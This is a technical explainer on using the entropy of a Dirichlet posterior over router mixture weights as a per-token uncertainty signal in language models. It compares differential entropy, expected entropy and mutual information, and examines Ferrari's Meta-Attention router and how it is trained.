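# Dirichlet posterior entropy as a per-token uncertainty signal, and how well such signals track errors

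## Background: tokens, routers and Dirichlet distributions

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In many recent models, several internal components can process each token, and the network blends their outputs in proportions it computes for that token. A few designs instead compute a probability distribution over possible sets of proportions. The spread of that distribution gives one number per token, which some researchers have proposed using as a measure of uncertainty.

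In *Meta-Attention* (Ferrari, 2026), for example, the components are three attention mechanisms, which are procedures that use the network's representations of other tokens to update its representation of one token. Full attention compares every pair of tokens, linear attention approximates that comparison with less computation, and local attention covers only a window of neighbours. For each token, a small network outputs a weight for each mechanism and an entropy that Ferrari calls routing uncertainty. Ferrari plans to save computation by running only the mechanism with the largest weight when this entropy is below a threshold. Otherwise, all three run and the network blends their outputs.

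Suppose such a network is answering a medical question, and the number is high at the token giving the dose. A doctor might want to use the number to decide whether to trust the dose. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) gives this kind of decision, about when to trust a prediction and when to defer it, as the reason for estimating uncertainty. Ferrari's number describes a mixture of attention mechanisms, so whether it also carries information about the dose is an empirical question. Asking that question properly requires terms from several sources.

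### Next-token prediction and entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program generates text by picking a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text.

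The probabilities come out of the last step of the network. After many layers of processing, the network holds a vector of numbers for the current position. A final linear layer turns that vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The largest probability, about 0.67 here, is the softmax confidence.

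Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, summarises how spread out a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when n options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the four listed words are treated as the whole distribution, the entropy after "So long and thanks for" is 1.21 nats, against a maximum of 1.39. After the model adds "all", Jurafsky and Martin's example gives "the" a probability of 0.77, and the entropy drops to 0.71 nats. The entropy was higher at the first position because English allows more continuations there, not because anything was wrong.

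### Mixture-of-experts layers

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update every token's vector. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and the feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. This design has become the norm. Li and Wicker found that, when they wrote, every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard used it.

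Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, sets out the usual sequence. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which yields one score per expert. Softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Top-k selection keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero, and the router rescales the survivors so that they again sum to 1. The layer then runs only the selected experts and adds up their outputs in proportion:

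y = Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i running over the selected experts

If three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and k = 2, the router selects the first two with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the third is not run.

Real routers differ in ways that affect how their uncertainty can be measured. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats the rescaling as optional and allows sigmoid scoring, which maps each expert's score separately to a value between 0 and 1. These values need not sum to 1, so they must be normalised before their Shannon entropy can be computed.

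The number of experts also limits the entropy of a router's weights. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. The entropy of its router's weights can reach 4.85 nats over all 128 experts but only 2.08 over the selected 8. Each token also has 48 sets of weights but only one next-token distribution, so computing a single "routing uncertainty" for a token requires choosing a layer or averaging across them in some way.

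A router can also mix components other than experts. Ferrari's network uses the same weighted sum to combine the outputs of the three attention mechanisms, and in the version Ferrari has built, all three run for every token.

### The Dirichlet distribution

An ordinary router outputs one vector of mixture weights, say (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) after rounding, with no indication of whether (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would have been nearly as plausible. A Dirichlet distribution adds this information by assigning a probability density to every possible vector of weights. With three components, the possible vectors fill a triangle. One component has all the weight at each corner, one has zero weight along each edge, and all three have equal weight at the centre.

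The distribution has one positive number per component, the concentration parameters α₁ to αₖ, and its density at a weight vector w is proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × … × wₖ^(αₖ−1)

The sum of the parameters is the total concentration, α₀. The average weight of component i is mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀, and the variance of that weight is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(α₀ + 1). Multiplying every parameter by ten therefore leaves the average mixture unchanged and concentrates the distribution more tightly around it. For example, the first component has an average weight of two thirds under both Dir(8, 2, 2) and Dir(80, 20, 20), but the standard deviation of that weight falls from 0.13 to 0.04.

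The exponents αᵢ − 1 determine the density's shape. When a parameter is above 1, the density falls to zero where that component's weight is zero, so large parameters produce a single peak inside the triangle. When a parameter equals 1, its exponent is zero and its term drops out, so Dir(1, 1, 1) is flat. When parameters are below 1, their exponents are negative and the density rises steeply towards the edges and corners.

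The router in *DirMoE* (2026) uses a Dirichlet to set its experts' shares and a separate mechanism to select the experts. The paper includes a formula for the average sum of squared weights over vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, which measures how unevenly the weight is divided. With three components, the sum is 1 when one component has all the weight and 1/3 when all three share it equally.

| Parameters | Average weight | Standard deviation of each weight | Average sum of squared weights | Where the density lies |
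|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1/3 each | 0.08 | 0.35 | In a hump around the centre |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 each | 0.24 | 0.50 | Evenly over the triangle |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1/3 each | 0.41 | 0.85 | Mostly at the corners |

All three rows have the same average mixture. Almost every draw from the first is an even blend, while almost every draw from the last assigns the token to one component, which varies from draw to draw. Which row is the most uncertain depends on the kind of entropy one computes.

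### Prior, posterior and counts

The Dirichlet is popular in large part because it is simple to update with data. For example, a spinner might land on red, blue or green with unknown probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. Before any spins, the starting distribution, or prior, is Dir(1, 1, 1), under which every set of probabilities is equally plausible. Nine spins then give red seven times and blue and green once each. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of these observations, which is proportional to w₁⁷ × w₂ × w₃. The Dirichlet density is also a product of powers, so the exponents add, and the updated distribution, or posterior, is Dir(8, 2, 2). *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives the general rule that each posterior parameter equals the prior parameter plus the number of times that outcome occurred.

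The posterior puts the chance of red at 8/12, or 0.67, a little below the observed 7/9 because the prior still has some influence. If ninety spins had come out in the same ratio, the posterior would be Dir(71, 11, 11), with a chance of red of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.04. In this setting, the total concentration is the number of observations plus three for the prior.

That meaning weakens when a neural network produces the parameters. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) trains networks to output non-negative "evidence" for each possible outcome and adds 1 to get the concentration parameters, so zero evidence gives the flat distribution. This evidence isn't a count of observations, but the training data do contain the outcomes it refers to. For mixture weights, the training data don't contain even that, because no text is labelled with the attention mechanism that should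 have handled each token. A router like Ferrari's has an amortised posterior, meaning that a small network maps each token directly to Dirichlet parameters, and a total concentration of 12 from such a router doesn't represent nine observations.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide predictive uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data, so even a perfect model of English could not predict with certainty which word follows "So long and thanks for". Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact probabilities of the possible labels for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels remained possible.

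A single list of probabilities can't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Ulmer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for each of two classes. The input may lie where the classes overlap, or the network may have no basis for a judgement. A distribution over probabilities can separate these cases, with a narrow peak at 0.5 for the ambiguous input and a flat spread for the unfamiliar one. This is the main reason to put a Dirichlet on a network's outputs.

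*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. In its example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit determines every label in a second region. Under the standard measure, all the uncertainty about a query in the second region is epistemic. More data from the first region would never reduce it, but one label from the second would remove it entirely. Calling uncertainty "reducible" therefore requires specifying which data could be collected.

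The division is even harder to apply to mixture weights, because the spread of a Dirichlet over attention mechanisms is neither noise in the text nor, directly, ignorance about the world. It may correlate with either, but the mathematics of the Dirichlet doesn't guarantee that.

### Routing, next token and correctness

A network's uncertainty about how to process a token, its uncertainty about which token comes next, and its probability of being wrong can each change while the other two stay fixed.

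Suppose a network's training text often continued the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and the network now gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that its Dirichlet over three components is nearly flat, because all three produce almost the same output for this prompt and training did not favour any one of them. The routing uncertainty is high and the next-token entropy is low, but the answer is wrong. If the same network had been trained on corrected text and gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, both measures could be exactly the same, although the answer would be right.

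The example is invented, but experiments support parts of it. Yoon and colleagues took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to mathematics problems and replaced the router's selection of experts in the last layer with each of 32 alternatives of the same size. On 79% of tokens, the alternatives gave the actual next token an average probability above 90%. On these tokens, the router's own selection gave it 99.6% and the best selection tried gave it 99.8%, so a router could be uncertain among those selections without visibly affecting the prediction. On the 7% of tokens where the alternatives averaged 50% or less, the router's selection gave the next token 40.2% and the best gave it 60.6%, so the selection mattered a great deal. Uncertainty about routing could therefore carry information about the next token at some positions but almost none at most positions. These figures measure the effect of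 changing the route, not the router's entropy, and they have no direct bearing on errors because every solution was correct.

A model can also be confident and wrong. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, point out that a model may faithfully repeat a falsehood from its training data, and that detectors built on internal signals treat such cases as low in uncertainty by design. They reduce this problem in their own tests by asking about events after the model's training, where wrong answers are mostly inventions. To label errors independently of the tested model, they use a second language model that compares each answer with reference evidence and marks the false spans. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the general case for this practice by distinguishing a model's predictive uncertainty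 from its predictive performance. For the doctor with the suspicious dose, the routing number is useful only if someone has checked it against doses known to be right or wrong.

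## What the entropy of a Dirichlet distribution measures

Dir(10, 10, 10), Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same mean, but which one is the most uncertain depends on the measure, and at least four are in use. Differential entropy is highest for Dir(1, 1, 1), mutual information is highest for Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and expected entropy is highest for Dir(10, 10, 10). The entropy of the mean is the same for all three. Papers call several of these measures "the entropy" or "the uncertainty" of an input, so readers have to check the formula to know what a reported number means.

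### The four formulas

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to values between the whole numbers, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for every positive whole number n. The digamma function ψ(x) is the derivative of log Γ(x). It is close to log x when x is large and close to −1/x when x is near zero. Dividing by the multivariate Beta function, B(α) = Γ(α₁) × … × Γ(αₖ) / Γ(α₀), makes the Dirichlet density integrate to 1. K is the number of components.

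Differential entropy is the average of minus the log density, taken over weight vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. The log density at w is Σᵢ (αᵢ − 1) log wᵢ − log B(α), and the average of log wᵢ is ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(α₀). Substituting one into the other gives

h(α) = log B(α) + (α₀ − K)ψ(α₀) − Σᵢ (αᵢ − 1)ψ(αᵢ)

Shannon entropy is never negative, but differential entropy can be, because a density can exceed 1. For example, Dir(1, 1, 1) has a density of 2 everywhere on a triangle of area one half, so its differential entropy is −log 2, or −0.69 nats.

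The entropy of the mean is the Shannon entropy of the average weights mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀:

H(m) = −Σᵢ mᵢ log mᵢ

It ignores the total concentration.

To get the expected entropy, one draws many weight vectors, computes the Shannon entropy of each, and averages the results. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, derive a closed form from the fact that multiplying a Dirichlet density by wᵢ gives another Dirichlet, up to a constant, with αᵢ raised by 1:

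E[H(w)] = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σᵢ (αᵢ/α₀) ψ(αᵢ + 1)

Mutual information is the difference between the last two:

I = H(m) − E[H(w)]

It is zero when every draw is the same vector and grows as the draws move away from their average. In a classifier, it is also how much seeing one true label would reveal about the class probabilities. For a router, the equivalent is how much a single component, picked at random according to the weights, would reveal about those weights. A router that blends its components never makes that pick, so it is more natural to interpret the quantity as disagreement between draws.

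Malinin and Gales treat the entropy of the mean as total uncertainty and the expected entropy as the part due to noisy or overlapping classes. They use both mutual information and differential entropy to measure "distributional uncertainty", which arises when an input is unlike the training data. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also lists both for that purpose. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, describe the split into expected entropy and mutual information as still the standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. But mutual information and differential entropy can disagree completely, as four small examples show.

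### Four distributions compared

All values are in nats. The last row is the prior in Ferrari's attention router, before any token has contributed evidence.

| Distribution | Differential entropy | Entropy of the mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | −0.69 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Dir(20, 20, 20) | −2.93 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.016 |
| Dir(50, 1, 1) | −5.90 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.016 |
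| Dir(0.01, 0.86, 0.71) | −95.1 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Dir(20, 20, 20) is a well-supported tie, in which nearly every draw is close to an even blend. Its mean has the same entropy as that of the flat Dir(1, 1, 1), but the other three quantities differ between the two. Dir(50, 1, 1) strongly favours one component. Its mutual information is almost the same as that of the tie, because draws within each distribution barely differ from one another.

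The last row is by far the most certain of the four when measured by differential entropy, but nearly as uncertain as the flat distribution when measured by mutual information. Mutual information is the more sensible measure here, since the parameters of this prior sum to only 1.58 and its draws vary widely between the second and third components.

### Why a low differential entropy is ambiguous

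Malinin and Gales also give a formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two Dirichlets, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are identical. Setting the second Dirichlet to the flat one and rearranging gives

h(α) = h(1, …, 1) − KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Differential entropy is therefore a constant minus the distribution's distance from the flat Dirichlet. It peaks when every parameter equals 1, which is why *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the flat Dirichlet as the training target for unfamiliar inputs. It falls as evidence raises the parameters above 1, but also as they drop below 1. Dir(10, 10, 10) and Dir(0.32, 0.32, 0.32) both have a differential entropy of about −2.3, but their mutual information is 0.03 and 0.56 respectively.

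A low value can therefore mean that the network has a lot of evidence, or that it has a sparse prior and no evidence. If a network starts from Dir(0.01, 0.86, 0.71) and adds evidence until it reaches Dir(1, 1, 1), the differential entropy rises from −95.1 to −0.69, even though the network has more evidence than before. Further evidence, up to Dir(20, 20, 20), lowers it to −2.93. Dir(20, 20, 20) still favours no component, so a low value doesn't imply that one component is the right choice, even when it does reflect evidence.

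A Dirichlet over three components can't have a differential entropy above −0.69, so any higher reported value must be measuring something else. Ferrari defines a token's routing uncertainty as differential entropy, but an initial check of the untrained network lists an entropy of about 1.06 nats, which is labeled as the entropy of the mean. The two entropies are on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one would be meaningless for the other.

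### The effect of one parameter near zero

The value of −95.1 comes almost entirely from the parameter of 0.01. When αᵢ is small, the term −(αᵢ − 1)ψ(αᵢ) is close to −1/αᵢ. Here that term is −99.6, log Γ(0.01) adds 4.6, and the remaining terms add up to −0.15. Removing the first component leaves Dir(0.86, 0.71), which has a differential entropy of −0.04, close to the maximum of 0 for two components.

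Reducing the same parameter from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the differential entropy from −95 to −993, but it lowers the component's average weight only from 0.6% to 0.06% and the mutual information only from 0.25 to 0.23. A small constant that a designer adds to keep a parameter positive can therefore affect the differential entropy more than anything the network has learned about the token does.

The same thing happens in distributions with plenty of evidence. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) compares Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98) with Dir(34, 34, 34). Both have a total concentration of 102, but their differential entropies are −199.1 and −3.45. Part of that gap comes from the difference between a clear preference and a tie, but most of it comes from the two parameters of 0.01. Dir(1, 1, 100) has the same total and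 still gives the third component an average weight of 98%, but its differential entropy is −7.25.

Nandy and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of parameters below 1. They trained image classifiers that output a Dirichlet over classes, using familiar images and unfamiliar ones from another dataset. One term in the training objective controlled the size of the parameters for the unfamiliar images. A positive coefficient on this term encouraged a flat distribution with parameters of at least 1, and a negative coefficient pushed the parameters below 1. The researchers then measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

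The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the unfamiliar test images came from TinyImageNet. With the positive coefficient, differential entropy and mutual information both scored 0.980. With the negative coefficient, mutual information scored 0.990, but differential entropy scored only 0.060 because it ranked the two kinds of image backwards, even though the classifier separated them very well.

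In these classifiers, confident correct predictions and unfamiliar images both had sharp Dirichlets, while misclassified familiar images had flatter ones, so reversing the measure's sign would not fully fix it. For detecting misclassified CIFAR-10 images, differential entropy had an AUROC of 0.662, compared with 0.926 for the largest class probability. Nandy and colleagues recommend combining the two scores.

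### Different numbers of components

The differential entropy of a flat Dirichlet with K components is −log (K − 1)!. It is 0 for two components, −0.69 for three, −8.5 for eight and −492 for 128, although all of these distributions are equally flat. A value of −5 would indicate considerable concentration with three components and is impossible with eight, where the maximum is −8.5.

Subtracting the flat value removes this offset but doesn't put the scores on a common scale. If every parameter is 20, the differential entropy is 2.2 nats below the flat value with three components and 7.7 nats below it with eight. The other three quantities lie between 0 and log K, so dividing them by log K at least gives them a common range. A designer who adds a fourth attention mechanism to a three-way router would have to reset any differential-entropy threshold.

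### Disagreement and ignorance

Mutual information avoids most of these problems, but it has critics too. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) propose that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, among other things, be highest for a uniform distribution over all possible probabilities, which researchers commonly use to represent complete ignorance.

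Mutual information fails this test. With two classes and a uniform distribution over the probability of the positive class, it is only 0.28 bits, while the expected entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when that probability is equally likely to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Wimmer and colleagues object that someone with this distribution knows a good deal, namely that the outcome is certain one way or the other. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

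A Dirichlet approaches that extreme case when all its parameters are equal and shrink towards zero. This is why Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.84, compared with 0.27 for the flat distribution. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) questions whether a flat distribution should carry more epistemic uncertainty than a mixture of two certainties. It also shows that one way of defining uncertainty through a loss function leads back to mutual information.

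The disagreement matters less for a router than it might seem. A high score for Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is correct if the score is meant to measure how much the mixture could change from one plausible set of weights to another, because each draw puts nearly all the weight on one component, and that component varies between draws. The total concentration, α₀, more directly measures how much evidence the router has. Later sections discuss vacuity, which is K/α₀.

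Expected entropy isn't a pure measure of noise in the data either. The flat Dirichlet has an expected entropy of 0.83 nats even though it reflects no data. Wimmer and colleagues found the same problem in trained models. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples, which shouldn't change how noisy the labels are, but in three of four cases the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and then fell. The early estimates had counted some of the models' lack of knowledge as noise in the data.

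### How the prior fixes the expected entropy

Statisticians met a related problem when estimating the entropy of a distribution from a few samples. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, study Dirichlet priors in which all K parameters have the same value β. They ask what Shannon entropy a vector drawn from such a prior is likely to have. The average is ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1), which is the expected-entropy formula with equal parameters, and they also give the variance:

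Var[H(w)] = (β + 1)/(Kβ + 1) × ψ₁(β + 1) − ψ₁(Kβ + 1)

where ψ₁ is the derivative of ψ. For three components and β = 1, the entropy of a draw is 0.83 nats with a standard deviation of 0.20, a fairly wide spread within the possible range of 0 to 1.10. For 128 components, it is 4.43 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, although the possible range runs from 0 to 4.85. A prior that treats all weight vectors as equally plausible is therefore nearly certain about their entropy. As Nemenman and colleagues put it, "fixing β specifies the entropy almost uniquely".

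Data correct this only slowly. Suppose a router with a flat prior receives ten units of evidence, all for one component. With three components, the expected entropy drops from 0.83 to 0.47. With 128, it drops only from 4.43 to 4.35, so the final value still mostly reflects the prior.

Nemenman and colleagues tested the effect on a distribution over 1,000 outcomes that was typical of β = 0.02. Estimates that assumed β = 0.001 or β = 1 were wrong but had narrow error bars. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) describes the same bias and notes that it persists at large sample sizes. Nemenman and colleagues propose averaging over many values of β, weighted so that every entropy is about equally likely in advance. On the distributions they drew from Dirichlet priors, this reduced the error to about 10% with as few as 30 samples.

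This result concerns the Shannon entropy of the drawn vectors, so it applies to expected entropy, not differential entropy. It matters most for routers with many components and much less for a three-way attention router, but that router's expected entropy should still be compared with its value under the prior before being interpreted as a property of the token.

### Choosing among the four

The entropy of the mean measures how evenly a router divides its weight on average, and is the only one of the four measures that describes a network whose output depends only on the average weights. Expected entropy indicates whether a typical plausible mixture is a blend or close to a single component. Mutual information measures how much the plausible mixtures differ from one another. Differential entropy measures how far the whole distribution is from flat, which is useful only if a flat distribution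 represents ignorance in the design being studied.

That condition holds when every parameter is at least 1. Huang's networks, in which every parameter starts at 1, satisfy it. They use differential entropy to decide when to stop computing. Under this restriction, a sparse distribution cannot produce low differential entropy. For a given number of components, very low differential entropy requires a large total concentration, and so a large amount of what the network treats as evidence.

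Even then, Huang notes that the score can rise for a time when new evidence contradicts the current belief. Adding nine units of evidence for the second component turns Dir(50, 1, 1) into Dir(50, 10, 1) and raises the differential entropy from −5.90 to −4.77, while the mutual information falls slightly, from 0.016 to 0.015. Differential entropy also depends on how the evidence is divided among the components. Weights near a corner have less room to vary, so Dir(200, 200, 200) has a higher differential entropy (−5.21) than Dir(50, 1, 1), despite having more than eleven times the total concentration.

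The best experimental evidence for differential entropy comes from Malinin and Gales. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to output a sharp Dirichlet for digits and a flat one for synthetic unfamiliar images. They then tested whether its uncertainty could separate digits from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters. On clean images, every measure of the network's uncertainty had an AUROC of at least 0.995. They then added heavy noise to the training and test images, which made the digits hard to tell apart. Differential entropy still had an AUROC of 0.998, but the AUROC of mutual information fell to 0.223, well below chance. For the entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.584.

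Differential entropy can separate an ambiguous digit from an unfamiliar character if the network gives the digit a narrowly peaked Dirichlet and the character a flat one. The network learned to do this partly from training images labelled as unfamiliar, and a router has no equivalent labels.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from detecting mistakes. When Malinin and Gales used the same kinds of score to find misclassified images, differential entropy was the weakest of the network's four measures on both datasets in their main comparison. Its AUROC was 0.929 on MNIST and 0.909 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.990 and 0.922 for the probability of the predicted class. They attribute the better results for that probability to its direct connection with the class the network predicts.

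## How a router is given a Dirichlet posterior

The Dirichlet in Ferrari's attention router starts from a fixed prior that favours attention that takes little compute, and a small network adds to that prior for each token. During training, a penalty limits how far the result moves from the prior. What the entropy of this distribution can measure depends on how these parts interact, especially on how training changes the total concentration.

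### From a token to mixture weights

Ferrari assigns each attention mechanism a fixed value for its resource use relative to full attention: 1.0 for full, 0.15 for linear and 0.30 for local. Each mechanism's prior parameter is 1 minus this value, plus 0.01, which gives 0.01, 0.86 and 0.71. The added 0.01 keeps the parameter for full attention above zero, as a Dirichlet requires. The prior's average weights are 0.6% for full attention, 54% for linear and 45% for local. The prior therefore encodes a preference for mixtures that use fewer resources, rather than the usual judgment about which values are plausible.

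For each token, a two-layer network takes the token's normalised vector, the vector's length and the token's position, and outputs three numbers. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), makes these numbers positive, and the router adds them to the prior:

αᵢ = βᵢ + δᵢ(x)

Here β is the prior, δ is the network's increments and α is the posterior. Suppose the network outputs 1, 0 and −1 for some token. Softplus turns these into increments of 1.31, 0.69 and 0.31, so the posterior is Dir(1.32, 1.55, 1.02). The mixture weights are the posterior's means: 0.34 for full attention, 0.40 for linear and 0.26 for local. Full attention got the largest increment, but linear attention has the largest weight because its prior value was much larger. The uncertainty U is the posterior's differential entropy, which is −0.79 here, close to the maximum of −0.69.

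An untrained network outputs numbers near zero, and softplus turns zero into 0.69. Adding 0.69 to every prior parameter gives average weights of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.38, close to the 0.21, 0.41 and 0.39 that Ferrari measured before training.

### The evidence lower bound

There is no record of which mixture was right for a token, so Ferrari trains the increments with variational inference, a standard method for this situation. It treats the mixture weights w as a hidden variable and the next token y as the observation. Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior over w given y, but computing it would mean running the rest of the network for every possible mixture. Variational inference instead picks the best approximation from a convenient family, here the Dirichlets that the small network can output.

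The criterion for "best" is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For any approximate posterior q and prior p,

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the log probability of the actual next token, averaged over w drawn from q. The second is the KL divergence of q from the prior. The two sides differ by the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior, so if the rest of the model stays fixed, raising the bound moves q closer to that posterior.

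Neural networks are usually trained by minimising a loss, so the bound has to change sign. The ordinary language-modelling loss, or task loss, is minus the log probability of the next token. The quantity to minimise is therefore

task loss + KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β))

Ferrari prints this loss with a minus sign in front of the KL term, which is probably a slip. A minus sign would reward the network for moving away from the prior, and the loss would have no minimum, since the KL divergence grows without limit as the total concentration rises. The paper's code listing returns the KL term with a positive sign, which makes sense if the training loop adds it to the task loss. The results also fit a plus sign, because the trained router moved weight away from full attention, as the prior favours.

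### What sets the total concentration

The code listing also computes each layer's output using only the posterior's average weights. Dir(2, 1, 1) and Dir(200, 100, 100) have the same averages, so they produce the same output and task loss. In that version, the task loss affects only the ratios between the parameters, and the KL term alone determines their scale.

The effect of the KL term can be worked out exactly. If the average weights mᵢ stay fixed while the total concentration α₀ changes, the derivative of the KL term is

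Σᵢ (αᵢ − βᵢ) × (mᵢψ₁(αᵢ) − ψ₁(α₀))

where ψ₁ is the derivative of the digamma function. The first factor is the increment, which is never negative. The second is always positive, because xψ₁(x) falls as x rises. A lower total concentration therefore always reduces the penalty, until one of the increments reaches zero and the parameters can't shrink any further without changing the averages. At that point, α₀ equals the largest of the ratios βᵢ/mᵢ.

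For a fully optimised network, the total concentration therefore depends only on the average weights and the prior. The table gives the result for three sets of weights. Softplus never outputs exactly zero, so a real network could only approach these values.

| Average weights | Lowest-penalty posterior (full, linear, local) | Total concentration | KL from the prior (nats) | U (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
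| One third each | (0.86, 0.86, 0.86) | 2.6 | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| 90% full attention | (14.13, 0.86, 0.71) | 15.7 | 7.4 | −4.0 |
| 90% linear attention | (0.01, 6.48, 0.71) | 7.2 | 0.9 | −98.2 |

In the last two rows, the router favours its chosen mechanism equally strongly. But the token that uses full attention has more than twice the total concentration, because its posterior has to outweigh a prior that favours the other two mechanisms. Differential entropy ranks the two tokens in the opposite order, by a wide margin, because the last row keeps the prior's parameter of 0.01. Neither difference reflects anything the network has learned about how reliable its choice is. A network trained briefly will not reach these optima, so its total concentration could carry other information, but this version of the loss does not encourage that.

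Ferrari's text describes a different procedure, in which the router draws the mixture weights at random from the posterior during training and uses the averages only at evaluation. Reparameterisation, which expresses each draw as a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise, lets gradients pass through the sampling step. The task loss then does depend on the total concentration. To a second-order approximation, its average is

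E[L(w)] ≈ L(m) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the average weights. Every covariance of a Dirichlet is proportional to 1/(α₀ + 1). If the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from their average, a higher total concentration avoids some of that cost. If all three mechanisms produce nearly the same output, H is close to zero and there is nothing to gain.

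This version of U would be easier to interpret because it would partly reflect how much the prediction depends on the mixture. A low U would suggest that the exact mixture matters for this token, but U still wouldn't measure whether the prediction is right.

The effect is also likely to be small when the KL term has its full weight. For an even three-way blend, raising the total concentration from 4 to 9 increases the KL term by 0.72 nats. If the task loss rises with the squared distance from the even blend, offsetting this increase requires that switching from the blend to any single mechanism add about 7 nats to the task loss. That would divide the probability of the correct next token by more than a thousand. A smaller coefficient on the KL term would reduce the required loss difference, but would also partly determine the scale of U.

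### Why the increments aren't counts

Ferrari's update has the same form as the one for the spinner, but its increments don't correspond to observed outcomes. The network computes them from the token's own vector, before it has any information about the next token. The loss also doesn't reward the network for tracking how well each mechanism has worked. Each token has its own hidden mixture weights and its own KL penalty, so evidence about one token's mixture isn't added to the evidence about another's.

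A simpler model shows how little evidence a single token could supply. Suppose the router averaged the next-token probabilities predicted by three mechanisms, instead of the vectors they output. After one observed token, the exact posterior would be a mixture of three Dirichlets, each with 1 added to a different mechanism's parameter. The total concentration would rise from 1.58 to 2.58 in all three, however well the mechanisms had predicted the token. Combining vectors inside a deep network is more complicated, so this limit doesn't apply exactly, but a total concentration in the hundreds would be hard to explain as evidence from one token.

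### What Ferrari's experiment measured

Ferrari tested the design on a very small two-layer language model that predicts text one character at a time. The model trained for 2,000 steps on 64-character sequences from a one-megabyte subset of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A second model had the same architecture and training but no KL term.

| | With the Dirichlet prior | Without it |
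|---|---|---|
| Projected cost, relative to full attention | 25.1% | 59.3% |
| Routing entropy | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Perplexity, relative to the model without the prior | 6.3% higher | – |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a 6.3% increase in perplexity means the loss rose by about 0.06 nats per character. Ferrari attributes the increase to the pressure against full attention and expects it to shrink in larger models, which have not yet been trained.

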